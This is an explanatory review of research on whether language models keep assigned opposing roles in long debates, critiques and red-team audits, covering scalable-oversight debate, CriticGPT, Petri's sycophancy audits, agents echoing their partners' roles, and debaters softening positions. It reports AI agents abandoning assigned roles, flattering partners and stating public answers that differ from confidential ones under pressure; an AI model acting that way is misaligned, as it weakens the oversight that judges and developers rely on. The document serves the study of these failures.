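# Whether assigned opposing roles last in long debates and critiques between language models

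## Debate, critique and red-teaming between models, and what keeping a role means

A large language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text and replies to text with text. Developers increasingly use one model to check another's output. People cannot review everything a model writes, and in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) expect models to reach a point where even experienced experts cannot reliably judge the output. Researchers call the search for ways around this limit scalable oversight.

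Several of the methods set one model against another. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. In critique, one model looks for faults in another's work. In red-teaming, one model tries to provoke another into behaving badly, so that developers learn of the weakness before the public does. Each method needs a model to go on doing an unfriendly job for as long as the exchange lasts. If a debater comes round to its opponent's answer, or a critic withdraws a sound objection, the judge gets less than the method promised. Whether models keep such roles over many turns, or drift toward their partner and concede, is an open question. (A turn is one message by one agent, meaning a model with a part to play; a round is one message by every agent.)

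### Three designs

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for a person to supervise a system that knows more than the person does. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a judge picks the winner. The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. A judge who could not find a flaw alone may still recognise it once an opponent points it out.

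*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of debate based on reading comprehension. The debaters can read a science-fiction story that the judge cannot. Each debater is assigned one of two answers to defend, and the debate runs for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. One question concerned a character named Teena, who goes on a hike with her neighbour Eddie. Answer A was that the two went prospecting, found no radioactivity and had lunch, and answer B was that Eddie taught her all about isotopes on the way.

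Debater B opened with a genuine quotation in which Eddie explains isotopes. Debater A replied that Eddie gives this explanation at dinner, after the hike, and quoted Teena's mother asking for it. B countered that the hike was also educational and quoted more of the same explanation. When A pressed the point about timing, B answered that Teena's role as a learner "extends beyond a single dinner conversation". The human judge chose A with 85 percent confidence. B never changed sides, though in its last argument it came close to conceding that the lesson took place at dinner.

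For critique, McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model that reads a question and an answer and returns comments, each attached to a quoted passage of the answer. In their example, a user wants a Python function that opens a file but refuses any file outside the directory "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with that name. The critic objects that a user could get past this check with a symbolic link, a file that points elsewhere on the disk, or with a directory whose name begins the same way, such as "/safedir2". It recommends a function that compares the paths properly. The exchange ends after this one turn, without a reply from ChatGPT, so the critic faces no counterargument that could make it yield.

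Newer designs let the other side answer. In the code-review procedure in *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026), a main agent writes a program, a reviewer lists concerns about it, and a critic examines the review. The reviewer and critic then exchange text for up to five rounds, stopping early if they agree, and the main agent edits the program only afterwards. If they agree, the verdict alone does not show whether the critic's objection was answered well or the critic merely gave in.

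The best-known red-teaming tool of this kind is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. An auditor model invents a situation and plays everyone in it except the target, the model under test. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) lists an independent safety evaluation of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 among Petri's other uses.

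The worked example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* tests for sycophancy, meaning agreement with someone because of what they want or believe rather than because of their reasons. The auditor plays a user at the start of a manic episode who has been awake for two days, wants to empty a savings account tonight and drive to Nevada, and asks for help with the trip. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can roll the conversation back. The auditor keeps a record of the discarded exchange but the target does not, so the auditor can try a softer request, such as asking for ideas for a spontaneous road trip. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lets an audit run for 30 turns by default, far longer than the debate about Teena. The judge also grades the auditor, and one of its scales flags audits in which the auditor failed to carry out a valid scenario.

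### Oversight debate and peer debate

"Debate" can also mean peer debate, which has nearly the opposite aim. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and may revise their own. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced a widely used form of it in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, mostly with three agents and two rounds. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) gives the general rule, in which each agent in round *t* receives the question and all the agents' answers from round *t* − 1, including its own, and writes an updated answer.

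Du and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a problem that asks for the total number of gems in a chest holding 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent answers 225, and the other gives the correct answer, 595 (175 + 140 + 280). After reading the other's working, the first agent revises its total to 560, and a round later to 595. The method is intended to make agents revise their answers in this way.

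Irving and colleagues give an example of oversight debate, which takes place before a judge. Asked where someone should go on vacation, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes two weeks. If Alice had instead used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient answer to Alaska. Irving and colleagues concede that holding debaters to their first answers is unnatural in a human discussion, where both sides learn from each other. They want it anyway, because the game is zero-sum (one side's gain is the other's loss) and the judge learns most when each side presses its best case.

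Oversight debate protocols differ in who picks the positions. In the 2018 proposal, the agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) assigns the positions, as do Khan and colleagues. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution and a critic decides whether to agree or disagree with it, after which neither may switch. The paper also describes an intermediate protocol from earlier work, in which one debater chooses a side and the other has to oppose it.

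A model's prior belief here means the answer it gives consistently when asked alone, before it has any role. A debater that chooses its position normally argues for its prior belief, but one that is assigned a position may have to argue against it. If that debater then changes sides, the cause could be the opponent's arguments or its own prior belief, and the change alone does not show which.

This is also why evidence from peer debate does not carry over directly to oversight debate. If half the agents in a peer debate changed their answers, that figure would be nearly useless for predicting what oversight debaters would do, because the agents did what the prompt asked and some of them had spotted a mistake. An oversight debater is told to keep its position, has a judge to persuade, and often defends an answer that it would not have picked. Similarly, an agent that keeps its answer throughout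 a peer debate is keeping its prior belief, which is weak evidence that it would go on defending an answer it had rejected when asked alone. Peer debate can still show that a partner's text has some influence, since in both settings a model reads another model's arguments before writing its next message. But only oversight debates can measure how strong that influence is on a debater told to resist it.

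### How a chat model holds a role

No switch inside the model makes it "Debater B". The same model, with the same internal parameters, often plays both sides, and the only difference between the two debaters is the text each receives. That text begins with an instruction, usually in a system prompt, a block that the operator writes and that stands ahead of the conversation. The messages so far follow it. If *I* is the instruction and *m*₁, *m*₂, … are the messages, the model draws its next message from a probability distribution

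*P*(*m*ₜ | *I*, *m*₁, …, *m*ₜ₋₁).

In the basic arrangement, the text is the model's only record of its role. The model processes the whole text again at each turn, and it plays Debater B only to the extent that the text makes Debater B's words the likely continuation.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) describes a model's behavior in dialogue as a kind of acting, in which the model continues the character it has played so far and draws on the many characters in its training text. On this account, an agent's earlier lines help define its role. If a debater concedes a little in its third message, that message is in the transcript when it writes its fourth, and a character who concedes is now a plausible one to continue.

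The instruction makes up a smaller share of the text as the exchange goes on. If the instruction is 300 words long and two debaters each write 150 words per round, it makes up a quarter of the text after three rounds and about 3 percent after thirty. A smaller share does not necessarily mean less influence, since one sentence at the start of a long document can govern all of it. How much influence the instruction loses is disputed.

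A model that is assigned a role also has a character that its developer trained into it, typically a helpful assistant. This makes the common term "persona drift" ambiguous. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) uses it to mean a model's growing departure from its assigned role, while *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) uses it to mean a gradual move away from the personality that the provider specified. A debater could drift away from its assigned role while moving closer to its trained personality, because a model that stops playing a stubborn advocate may be returning to being an agreeable assistant.

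Designers can do more to maintain a role than write an instruction. Khan and colleagues restate the assigned answer immediately before each new argument, and they show the debater its opponent's words as a quoted transcript inside a single request. In *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, the system prompt sets out an agent's identity, objective and measure of success, and each later message from the partner arrives as new input, as in an ordinary conversation. A role might last under one arrangement but not the other.

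Some designs build part of the role into the setup rather than the text. The critic in *Artificial Organisations* (2026) is told to be blunt, but it also has no access to the source documents behind the draft it reviews, so it cannot excuse a weak passage by saying that the sources support it. The protocol of Elasky and colleagues similarly bans debaters from switching sides, though it cannot make them argue well for the side they are on.

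### Position, function and voice

An agent can lose part of its role, so it helps to distinguish three parts. The *position* is what the agent defends, such as answer B or the objection that a path check is insecure. The *function* is the work it does, such as attacking a case, testing a system or refusing a request. The *voice* is its wording and tone.

In a debate between two models about why a bridge collapsed, Debater A is assigned to argue for corrosion and Debater B for overloading. A points to photographs in which two of the main hangers have rusted through. B might answer, "What a lazy argument. Obviously the rust brought the bridge down, and my opponent still can't get the engineer's name right." This B sounds hostile but has abandoned its position. Or B might answer, "Thank you, those photographs are striking. But the hangers had been in that state for six years of normal traffic,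 and the deck fell on the one night when three loaded gravel trucks crossed together. I still think it was the load." This B is courteous and admits a fact, but it holds its position and performs its function by giving the judge a reason to doubt A's explanation. A third B might repeat "it was overloading" every round and never mention the photographs, in which case it keeps its position but no longer performs its function.

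Here *concession* means that an agent gives up some or all of the position or objection it had to maintain. *Role loss* is broader and means that the agent has stopped doing its assigned job, whether or not it admits this. The broader term is the useful one for red-team agents. Petri's auditor has no answer to defend and is supposed to sound like an excited user, so it can fail only in its function, for instance by starting to counsel the target's imaginary user instead of testing the target. Shekkizhar and colleagues use the term *echoing* for when an agent speaks as if it had its partner's identity. Echoing can affect an agent's position, voice and function at once.

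A study that measures one part may therefore reveal little about the others. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) measures them separately. Each debater labels how far it agrees with the message it is answering, a model outside the debate grades the agreement in the reply, and Qian records which answer the debater now selects. Qian also instructs the debaters to use a friendly, neutral or hostile tone on each turn. However, the debaters start with their own opinions, so the design tests chosen positions, not assigned ones.

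### Three views

Research findings support three different expectations about what happens when two models with opposing roles talk for a long time. The first is that roles weaken with length, because the opening instruction has less influence as the transcript fills with the partner's words. The second is that positions mostly hold, and the changes are chiefly in tone and professed agreement. The third is that the outcome depends on the incentives and rules of the exchange, so debaters that are trained to win or forbidden to switch sides would keep their opposing positions in cases where models in an ordinary conversation would converge.

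## The case that roles weaken as a conversation lengthens

The case can begin with arithmetic. Suppose that an agent still in its role at the start of turn *t* loses the role during that turn with probability *h*ₜ, and never gets it back. The probability that it still has the role after *n* turns is

(1 − *h*₁)(1 − *h*₂) … (1 − *h*ₙ).

If *h*ₜ is 2 percent at every turn, about 6 percent of agents lose the role within three turns and about 45 percent within thirty. Such an agent would look dependable in a three-round test but lose its role in nearly half of its thirty-turn exchanges, even though the role is no weaker at turn thirty than at turn one. Roles weaken only if *h*ₜ rises as the conversation goes on. The proposed reasons for a rise are that the instruction becomes a smaller share of the text and the agent's own slips build up in the transcript. The best evidence for a rise comes from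 simulated sales conversations.

### Buyers that start to sell

In November 2025, Shekkizhar and colleagues at Salesforce published a study of agents that bargain with each other. In three settings, a customer agent negotiated with a seller agent over a hotel room, a car or a supply contract. In a fourth, a medical consultation, the agents played a patient and a doctor. The researchers paired 22 variants of the customer model with three versions of the seller, for 66 configurations, and collected more than 2,500 conversations.

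Each agent had its own instructions, tools and scoring rule, and the agents shared only the messages they exchanged. In the published prompt, the hotel customer is to book one night in a room with a king-size bed and Wi-Fi for at most $150. The customer gains a point for every dollar below that limit and loses one for every dollar above it. The hotel agent earns ten points for completing a booking and a tenth of a point for each dollar of profit. The setup allowed about 12 turns per agent, though most completed sales took fewer than ten.

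The researchers looked for a failure called echoing, in which an agent takes on its partner's role. In one run, a customer agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro booked a king room for $140, and the hotel agent confirmed the reservation. The customer agent then confirmed it again, to "Mr. Smith", and added, "We look forward to welcoming you to the Business Center Hotel!" In another run, the buyer was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers). The supplier had no details on the battery cells the buyer wanted, so the buyer wrote a formal sales offer for 100,000 of them at $3.20 each.

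GPT-4o graded the conversations, marking whether either agent had taken on the other's role and at which message. On 150 conversations that people also labelled, its grades matched theirs 91.1 percent of the time. But when the researchers gave one sample to several grading models, GPT-4o found echoing in 28 percent of the conversations and GPT-4.1 in 46 percent. The grades are therefore better for comparing the tested models than for estimating how common echoing is.

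Echoing rates ranged from about 5 to about 70 percent, depending on the model and the domain. The table gives the share of completed conversations with echoing for some of the customer models.

| Customer model | Three sales domains | Medical consultation |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64–73% | 15–18% (Flash and Pro) |
| GPT-4o | 17–58% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 5–13% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 2–10% | 2% |
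| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% on average | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 9.1% on average | 0% |

Extra reasoning barely reduced echoing. Reasoning models echoed in 32.7, 32.8 and 32.9 percent of conversations at low, medium and high effort, compared with 37.7 percent for models without reasoning. In the written reasoning that the researchers could inspect, the models seldom checked whether a reply suited their assigned role.

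More detailed prompts did not solve the problem either. The shortest version identified the agent only as a customer agent. A second version described a person who needs a room and wants good value. The longest added that the agent represented only the customer's interests and had no responsibility for the hotel's revenue. Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed between 64 and 73 percent under all three, and the OpenAI models gave mixed results. Still, the longest hotel prompt is a fairly weak test of what instructions can do, because it does not forbid the agent to talk like hotel staff, and every version includes an instruction to be "conversational and friendly".

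Changing the reply format reduced echoing much more. The researchers required each reply to have one field naming the agent's role and another holding its message, and passed only the message to the partner. Echoing fell to an average of 9 percent, but that average covers only GPT and Claude Sonnet models, because the Gemini models could not combine this format with their tools. Since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest rates, the drop is smaller than comparing 70 percent with 9 percent would suggest.

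In another attempt to remind the agents of their roles, the software appended the identity instruction every few turns to the agent's own latest message in its history. This didn't stop the echoing, and the agents began copying the reminder into their messages to their partners. So a reminder can help, but its placement matters. The two-field format makes the model name its role just before it writes, whereas the failed version altered a message the agent had already sent.

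The paper's most quoted figure is that 93 percent of conversations ended in a completed transaction despite the echoing. This is the share of all runs that finished, and the grader examined only those runs, so readers cannot tell from it whether echoing makes a sale more or less likely to collapse. But a developer who counted only completed sales would have missed the problem.

### Whether length is the cause

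The grader placed the first echoing message at turn 7.6 on average (median 8), and conversations with echoing lasted 9.6 turns on average. If both figures count turns the same way, echoing tended to start late. If the risk *h*ₜ were constant, the average onset in a conversation of that length would be around turn 5 or earlier. The later onset supports the stronger claim that the risk rises, and Shekkizhar and colleagues suggest that the model's attention to its instructions may decay.

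Closing the deal, rather than the length of the conversation, may trigger echoing. In a ten-turn sale, the parties close at about turn 8, when someone has to repeat the room, the price and the dates. That is normally the seller's job. The customer who welcomed Mr. Smith did so only after the hotel had confirmed the booking. If closing is the trigger, a buyer who haggled for thirty turns would not start echoing until about turn 28, and a conversation without a closing stage might never produce echoing. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because its conversations were all short and nearly always ended in a deal.

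Two other findings either fit the decay account poorly or leave it open. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, the most reliable of the OpenAI models, echoed, they tended to do so at about turn 3 or 4, although these averages rest on few cases. Conversations with echoing were also only about one turn longer than those without it (9.6 turns against 8.7). Longer conversations may give agents more chances to echo, but echoing can also lengthen a conversation, since a redundant confirmation like the one to Mr. Smith adds a turn.

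### Three proposed causes

*SPASM* (Luo and Laban, 2026), a paper on generating artificial conversations, proposes three causes for this kind of failure: a confusing transcript, a pull toward assistant behavior, and a feedback loop between the agents. In its simulations, a client with an invented life story talks to a responder about a problem such as debt or retirement.

Developers train chat models on conversations with messages labelled "user" and "assistant", and the models learn to write the assistant's part. When two models talk, a program decides which labels each one sees. If both see the same labelled transcript, one model's own words appear to come from the other speaker. On this account, a model loses its role because of the labels, which can happen early in a conversation. One of Luo and Laban's examples fits this explanation. A client overwhelmed by financial planning asks for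 help, is told to start with the basics, and in its second message asks the responder, "Have you thought about creating a budget first?"

The fix is to store each message with its true speaker and relabel the history for whichever agent writes next. If message *k* has speaker *s*ₖ and content *c*ₖ, agent *i* receives the pairs (φᵢ(*s*ₖ), *c*ₖ), where φᵢ(*s*ₖ) is "self" if *s*ₖ = *i* and "partner" otherwise. The content and order of the messages stay the same.

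Luo and Laban compared the two formats in conversations of up to 20 messages, using all nine client–responder pairings of GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen-Plus. Human annotators found echoing in 9 to 82 percent of conversations with the standard transcript, depending on the pairing, and in none with the relabelled one. A grading model flagged 3 to 24 percent of the relabelled conversations, but the annotators rejected those cases. Only the format changed, so mislabelling must have been necessary for the echoing in this setup.

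Incorrect labels probably don't fully explain the Salesforce results. The code that Shekkizhar and colleagues published for their failed reminder searches an agent's history for the latest "assistant" message and treats it as the agent's own. This suggests that each customer agent's own words were already labeled correctly. If so, echoing occurred at rates up to about 70 percent despite correct labels.

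An even simpler fault can look like a fading role. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) investigates a long-running agent that lost its assigned persona. The software included the persona instructions on the first turn but omitted them from every later one, while keeping the conversation history. To an observer, the agent would have seemed to lose its persona gradually. Any study of long exchanges therefore has to check that the model receives its instructions at every turn.

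Training rewards chat models for cooperating, explaining things and offering solutions. Few training examples put them in the role of someone who wants help, complains or walks away. Luo and Laban expect a model in such a role to drift back toward acting like an assistant. If they are right, models playing customers and patients should lose their roles more often than models playing sellers and doctors, the drift should be toward giving service, and correct labels should reduce it without ending it.

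The Salesforce study fits the first of these predictions, since customer agents did most of the echoing. But part of the imbalance comes from the design, because the researchers chose three sellers with low echoing rates and tested a much wider range of customers. One customer agent's reasoning is more suggestive. Once the booking was made, the model planned a polite farewell and wrote that "the user wouldn't care about my utility score anyway". The "user" was apparently the hotel agent, which the model was treating as someone to serve.

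Luo and Laban also measured a subtler change. They asked the client about its values, its way of coping with stress and its motivation, once before the conversation and again at intervals during it. An embedding model turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the researchers calculated

drift at turn *t* = 1 − cos(*E*(*A*₀), *E*(*A*ₜ)),

where *A*₀ is the original answer, *A*ₜ the later one and *E* the embedding. The result is 0 when the two embeddings point the same way, and grows as they diverge. Relabelling reduced drift on most questions but did not remove it, and for DeepSeek's answers about motivation it made no reliable difference. The remaining drift is what the assistant pull predicts. It is weak evidence, however, because a worried client who receives good advice might reasonably describe its way of coping differently afterwards.

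For more direct evidence one has to look inside a model. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, had the model Qwen 3.5 9B reflect on the same dialogue twice, once as the user and once as the assistant. They recorded the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text, and averaged the difference over many dialogues:

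*v* = average of [*h*(*d*, user) − *h*(*d*, assistant)],

where *h* stands for the activations on dialogue *d*. The direction *v* then serves as a gauge of how far the model is in the user's role at a given moment. It points away from traits such as "accommodating" and "cooperative".

The researchers applied this gauge to 100 conversations of 20 to 40 messages in which the model played a user. The reading declined as the conversations went on, under all four prompts they tried. This is some of the better evidence that length itself matters, because the conversations were longer than the Salesforce sales and nothing in the design links the decline to closing a deal. However, the gauge mostly measures voice. Its correlation with how closely the simulated user matched a real one was 0.52 for writing style and only 0.20 for behavior in the interaction. A model could therefore lose much of the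 user's style while still asking for what the user wanted.

*ISE* (2026), which describes a method for generating conversations between users and computer-operating agents, also reports this tendency and calls it "role drift". Its prompt for the simulated user includes an instruction to keep to the user's side of the exchange.

One possible cause is a feedback loop, since each agent's output is the other's input. If a client gives one piece of advice, the responder may treat that as normal in its next reply, which makes the client more likely to give advice again. Luo and Laban expect small slips to grow this way until the two agents sound alike. Of the possible causes, this one most clearly predicts a rising *h*ₜ. It also predicts that one agent's slip makes a slip by its partner more likely, and that an agent would drift less if its partner read from a fixed script.

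In some transcripts, one model slips out of its role and its partner goes along with it. In one car sale, the buyer offered to include a backup camera, as though it owned the car, and the dealer replied that this sounded like a great deal and began the paperwork. Late in the conversation about budgeting, the client told the responder, "I'm here for you", and the responder thanked it.

Evidence from many conversations also suggests that the models influence each other. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* compares debates between two different models with debates in which each model faces a copy of itself. After 20 turns, the final messages of the two different models were on average 23.6 percent closer in meaning than the final messages they produced with their own copies. This is an example of entrainment, in which a speaker grows more like its partner. Across pairs,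 the figure ranged from 68 percent for GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano to slightly below zero for Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash. Claude Haiku moved least toward its partners, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most.

None of this isolates a feedback loop, because two models can influence each other without small slips growing into large ones. A direct test would run the same agent with a live partner and with a recorded one. Jeong and colleagues ran only the recorded condition. The assistant in their 20-to-40-message conversations followed the course of a recorded exchange, so it could not adapt to the simulated user's slips, yet the user-role reading still fell. A role can therefore fade without a responsive partner. Whether a responsive partner makes it fade faster remains untested, as does the effect of the model's own earlier messages, which stayed in its context throughout.

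Of the three causes, only the confusing transcript has been tested directly, and it is also the easiest to fix. The assistant pull has indirect support from several sources. The feedback loop is plausible but has the least evidence, even though the claim that roles weaken progressively depends on it more than on the other two.

### From sales to debates

The main objection to applying these results to debate is that the setups, as Shekkizhar and colleagues write, "are not adversarial". A buyer and a seller want different prices, but both want a sale, and a more expensive room with a view can leave both better off. A successful negotiation ends in agreement, whereas a debater in a zero-sum debate loses if it agrees with its opponent. An agent whose instructions reward a deal and ask for friendliness therefore has reasons to accommodate its partner that a debater lacks.

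Debate roles also differ from buyer and seller roles. A buyer and a seller do different jobs, and the seller's job closely resembles the customer-service work that chat models do every day, so a customer agent that slips out of its role has a familiar one to slip into. Two debaters do the same job for opposite answers. A debater that took over its opponent's identity would have to start arguing for the opponent's answer, which is a much larger change than borrowing a phrase from a hotel receptionist. The pull toward acting like an assistant might still make a debater more accommodating, but assistants also defend a given answer when asked.

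An echoing agent can speak like the other side and still bargain for its own. The car dealer had asked for $35,500 and another $500 for the camera. The buyer, speaking like a salesman, announced a price of $35,000 with the camera included, and the dealer accepted. The buyer had lost its own voice completely but still got the car for $1,000 less. In a hotel conversation, by contrast, a customer agent asked whether the hotel would like to finalize the booking at $160, which is $10 over the limit in the published prompt. The grader counts both as echoing. An oversight debate could still work if a debater echoed the way the car buyer did, since the judge would still hear a good argument for the assigned answer. Comparing the prices that echoing and non-echoing buyers paid would show how often agents that lose their voice also end up in a worse position.

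The Llama results also raise a difficulty for the claim that a growing transcript is enough to wear down any model's role. The small and fairly old Llama 3.1 models kept their roles as buyer and seller better than most of the larger models, echoing in about a tenth of the sales, far less than Gemini 2.5 Flash. Shekkizhar and colleagues conclude that training matters more than size, which agrees with the assistant-pull account but not with a general law of decay. However, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate of any model in the medical consultations, so a debate designer cannot assume that a low or high rate in one setting will hold in another.

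The relationship between the agents may also matter more than the number of turns. Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ran five-round discussions between agents whose jobs gave them reasons to disagree, for example over whether to submit a manuscript. At each turn, an agent stated its choice both publicly and in a confidential reply. Without added pressure, the two answers differed in about 3 percent of cases. When an agent could lose something by disagreeing, such as a sponsor's support, they differed in roughly 40 percent, and the public answer often moved toward the partner's position. Both conditions had five rounds, so length cannot explain the gap. But this measure does not track whether an agent's position changes between the first round and the last.

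Observations of actual debates go back to 2023, when Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues had a GPT-3.5 persuader argue for a claim against a GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 debater (*How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*). They told the persuader to avoid agreeing to disagree, but over several rounds the two sides tended to find common ground or exchange pleasantries. The researchers assigned one moderator model to watch for loops of pleasantries, and they stopped every debate that went beyond ten rounds.

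The observation is often relevant to discussions of drift, but it is a remark about method and doesn't include a count of how many debates went this way. Only the persuader had an assigned position. The debater's prompt asked it to analyze the claim and say whether it agreed, so it was free to change its position. Even so, GPT-3.5 ended up agreeing in only 16 percent of the debates that began in disagreement, and GPT-4 in 20 percent. The ten-round limit also excluded the longer exchanges that would have shown what happened next.

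The closest test so far is in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, which assigned one model to support a proposal, such as free college tuition, and another to oppose it in 20-turn debates. After every turn, each model rated its agreement with several statements on a five-point scale. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved toward neutral answers in both roles, and some GPT opposers became more supportive. Grok 4.1 remained strongly supportive throughout, but it also leaned toward support when it had no assigned side. Its prior belief may therefore partly explain its firmness, and prior beliefs may also partly explain the GPT models' changes.

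These results show that an assigned position can soften over 20 turns, which the sales study could not show. But the conditions favored softening. The system prompt placed the models in an online discussion forum and called for thoughtful, well-reasoned opinions. It assigned each model a belief in a viewpoint but did not require the model to defend it to the end. There was no judge and no reward for winning. The ratings also come from the models' own answers to a questionnaire, so a debater could rate itself as neutral while continuing to argue its side.

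The echoing result therefore extends best to debates that resemble the sales, where the role appears only in an opening prompt, the opponent's messages arrive as ordinary chat, and the instructions don't penalize agreement. It extends less well to a protocol like that of Khan and colleagues. Their debaters restate the assigned answer before each argument, which resembles the two-field reply that cut echoing to 9 percent, and they quote the opponent, which avoids the confusion over who said what. But those debates last three rounds, and in the sales most models that echoed did so only after about seven turns, so success over three rounds doesn't rule out that a role would have failed by the tenth.

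## The case that positions mostly hold

On the second view, a model usually ends a conversation with the answer it started with, even if it agrees warmly with its partner in every message. The partner easily changes the model's tone and how much agreement it expresses, but rarely its answer. The proposed mechanism is the same one that was supposed to make slips accumulate, which is that a model continues the text in front of it. Once that text contains the model's own statement that the answer is B, B becomes the likely continuation, whatever the partner has written since. If this is right, echoing and converging vocabulary are poor predictors of whether a debater will still defend its answer in the last round.

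### Expressed agreement and actual answers

The main evidence for this view is Qian's September 2026 study. It uses 50 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of multiple-choice questions from international surveys. These questions have no correct answer, so a model that changes its answer isn't simply correcting a mistake.

Three committees discussed the questions. One consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, one of three different GPT-5.6 models, and one of Terra, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Each member first chose an option alone and wrote a paragraph defending it. The members then debated either in pairs for four turns, two each, or all three together in chains of five turns.

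At every turn, the member received a friendly, neutral or hostile instruction. The friendly instruction was to look for common ground and concede readily. The hostile one was to attack every position, including the member's own, and to agree only if "genuinely convinced after trying hard to refute". The neutral one added nothing. The member then wrote a reply, labelled how far it agreed with the message it was answering, and stated its current option and position. The other members saw only the reply.

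Qian analyzes these debates in five layers:

- Layer A is the agreement label that a member gives its own reply, on a four-level scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree".
- Layer B is the agreement in the reply's text, which Gemini 3.8 Flash graded without seeing the label or the tone instruction.
- Layer C is the change in a member's option and position since its previous turn.
- Layer D is the strength of a position, which comes from the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers.
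- Layer E is the difference between a member's first answer and its last.

The tone instruction strongly affected layer A. Across all the committees, members strongly agreed in 70.7 to 96.3 percent of friendly replies and in 9.5 to 19.3 percent of hostile ones. The table gives the figures for the two-member debates, with the layer C result in the last column.

| Committee | Strong agreement, friendly | Neutral | Hostile | Turns with a changed option |
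|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 92.3% | 87.3% | 16.7% | 4.1% |
| Same family | 81.0% | 69.7% | 19.3% | 5.2% |
| Mixed family | 70.7% | 66.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

Hostile instructions seldom produced outright opposition. Copies of the same model mostly chose "leaning agree", while members of the mixed committee chose "leaning disagree" in 44 percent of their hostile replies to a single partner. Only 9 of 7,797 replies were labeled "strongly disagree". Layer B largely confirms the labels, since Gemini's grade matched the member's own in 82 to 92 percent of sampled replies. However, Gemini graded 19 to 28 percent of the "leaning agree" replies, depending on the committee, as strong agreement.

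The answers changed far less. In layer E, 92.2 to 96.6 percent of final options matched the initial ones, depending on the committee and its size. The least stable member was Terra in debates with other GPT-5.6 models, where it ended on a different option than it started with in 12.4 percent of cases.

One exchange shows how a hostile debate can leave both models' answers unchanged. Terra and Inkling both completely disagreed that a university education matters more for a boy than for a girl. Under a hostile instruction, Terra objected to Inkling's reasons that university is equally important for everyone and that it is a fundamental human right. Terra still labeled its reply "strongly agree" because it shared Inkling's conclusion. Inkling accepted both corrections and kept its answer.

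This example also shows a weakness in the headline figures. Two members that start with the same answer have little reason to switch, so their stability doesn't show resistance to persuasion. In the two-member debates, only about 12 percent of sampled turns in the same-model committee and about 26 percent in the mixed-family committee followed a "leaning disagree" reply from the partner. Combining the published rates for those turns gives much higher switching rates of roughly 22 percent for the same model, 21 percent for the same family and 11 percent for the mixed family. Members mostly switched when they strongly agreed with the objection. When they disagreed with it, they switched at most 3.1 percent of the time.

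A rate of 4 or 5 percent is therefore too low an estimate for debates in which every message opposes the previous one. In a supplementary experiment closer to that situation, Qian privately told one member of each mixed-family pair to argue, in one reply only, against the central conclusion of the message it was answering. Every challenger labeled its own reply as doing so. Seventy-six percent of the partners' replies leaned toward disagreement, compared with 26 percent when the same debates ran without the instruction. But only 7.7 percent of the partners changed their option, compared with 6.4 percent without the instruction.

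Members may have resisted these challenges better because the challengers had no new points to make. In a natural debate, an objection often comes from a member that has noticed a problem with an answer. For example, Terra at first answered that homosexuality is "not a moral issue", since an orientation harms nobody. Inkling replied that readers of the survey question would ordinarily take it to be about whether gay relationships are acceptable, and that Terra's answer could look evasive. In response, Terra switched to "morally acceptable". A challenger that has to invent an objection to a view it shares will less often find a point like this.

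### A firm conclusion with softer reasons

A model can become less sure of an answer without changing it, and layer D tests for this. Before a language model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it assigns a probability to every possible token. If a researcher asks for a single letter as the answer, the probabilities of the letters show how close the model was to choosing differently. Qian measured these probabilities for Qwen and Inkling in separate requests that were kept out of the debate.

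The first probe asks for an option on the original question. If *c* is the option that the member chose at its previous turn *t*′, and *p*ₜ is the distribution just before turn *t*, the change is

Δ*p* = *p*ₜ(*c*) − *p*ₜ′(*c*).

The models' probabilities for the options they already held changed little. On average, Qwen's rose from 92.1 to 95.5 percent and Inkling's from 96.3 to 96.9. After a partner's objection, Qwen's rose by 3.0 points and Inkling's fell by 1.3.

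These averages leave out each member's first turn, when the probability jumped. Qwen gave its eventual option a probability of 45.9 percent when it had seen only the question, and 93.0 percent once it had stated that option. Qian attributes the jump to having stated an answer. This is the most direct support for the mechanism behind the second view. The mechanism might apply to assigned positions too, because a debater told to defend B has also committed itself to B in writing after its first speech. But a probability of 93 percent need not reflect a strong conviction, since much of it could come from consistency with the transcript.

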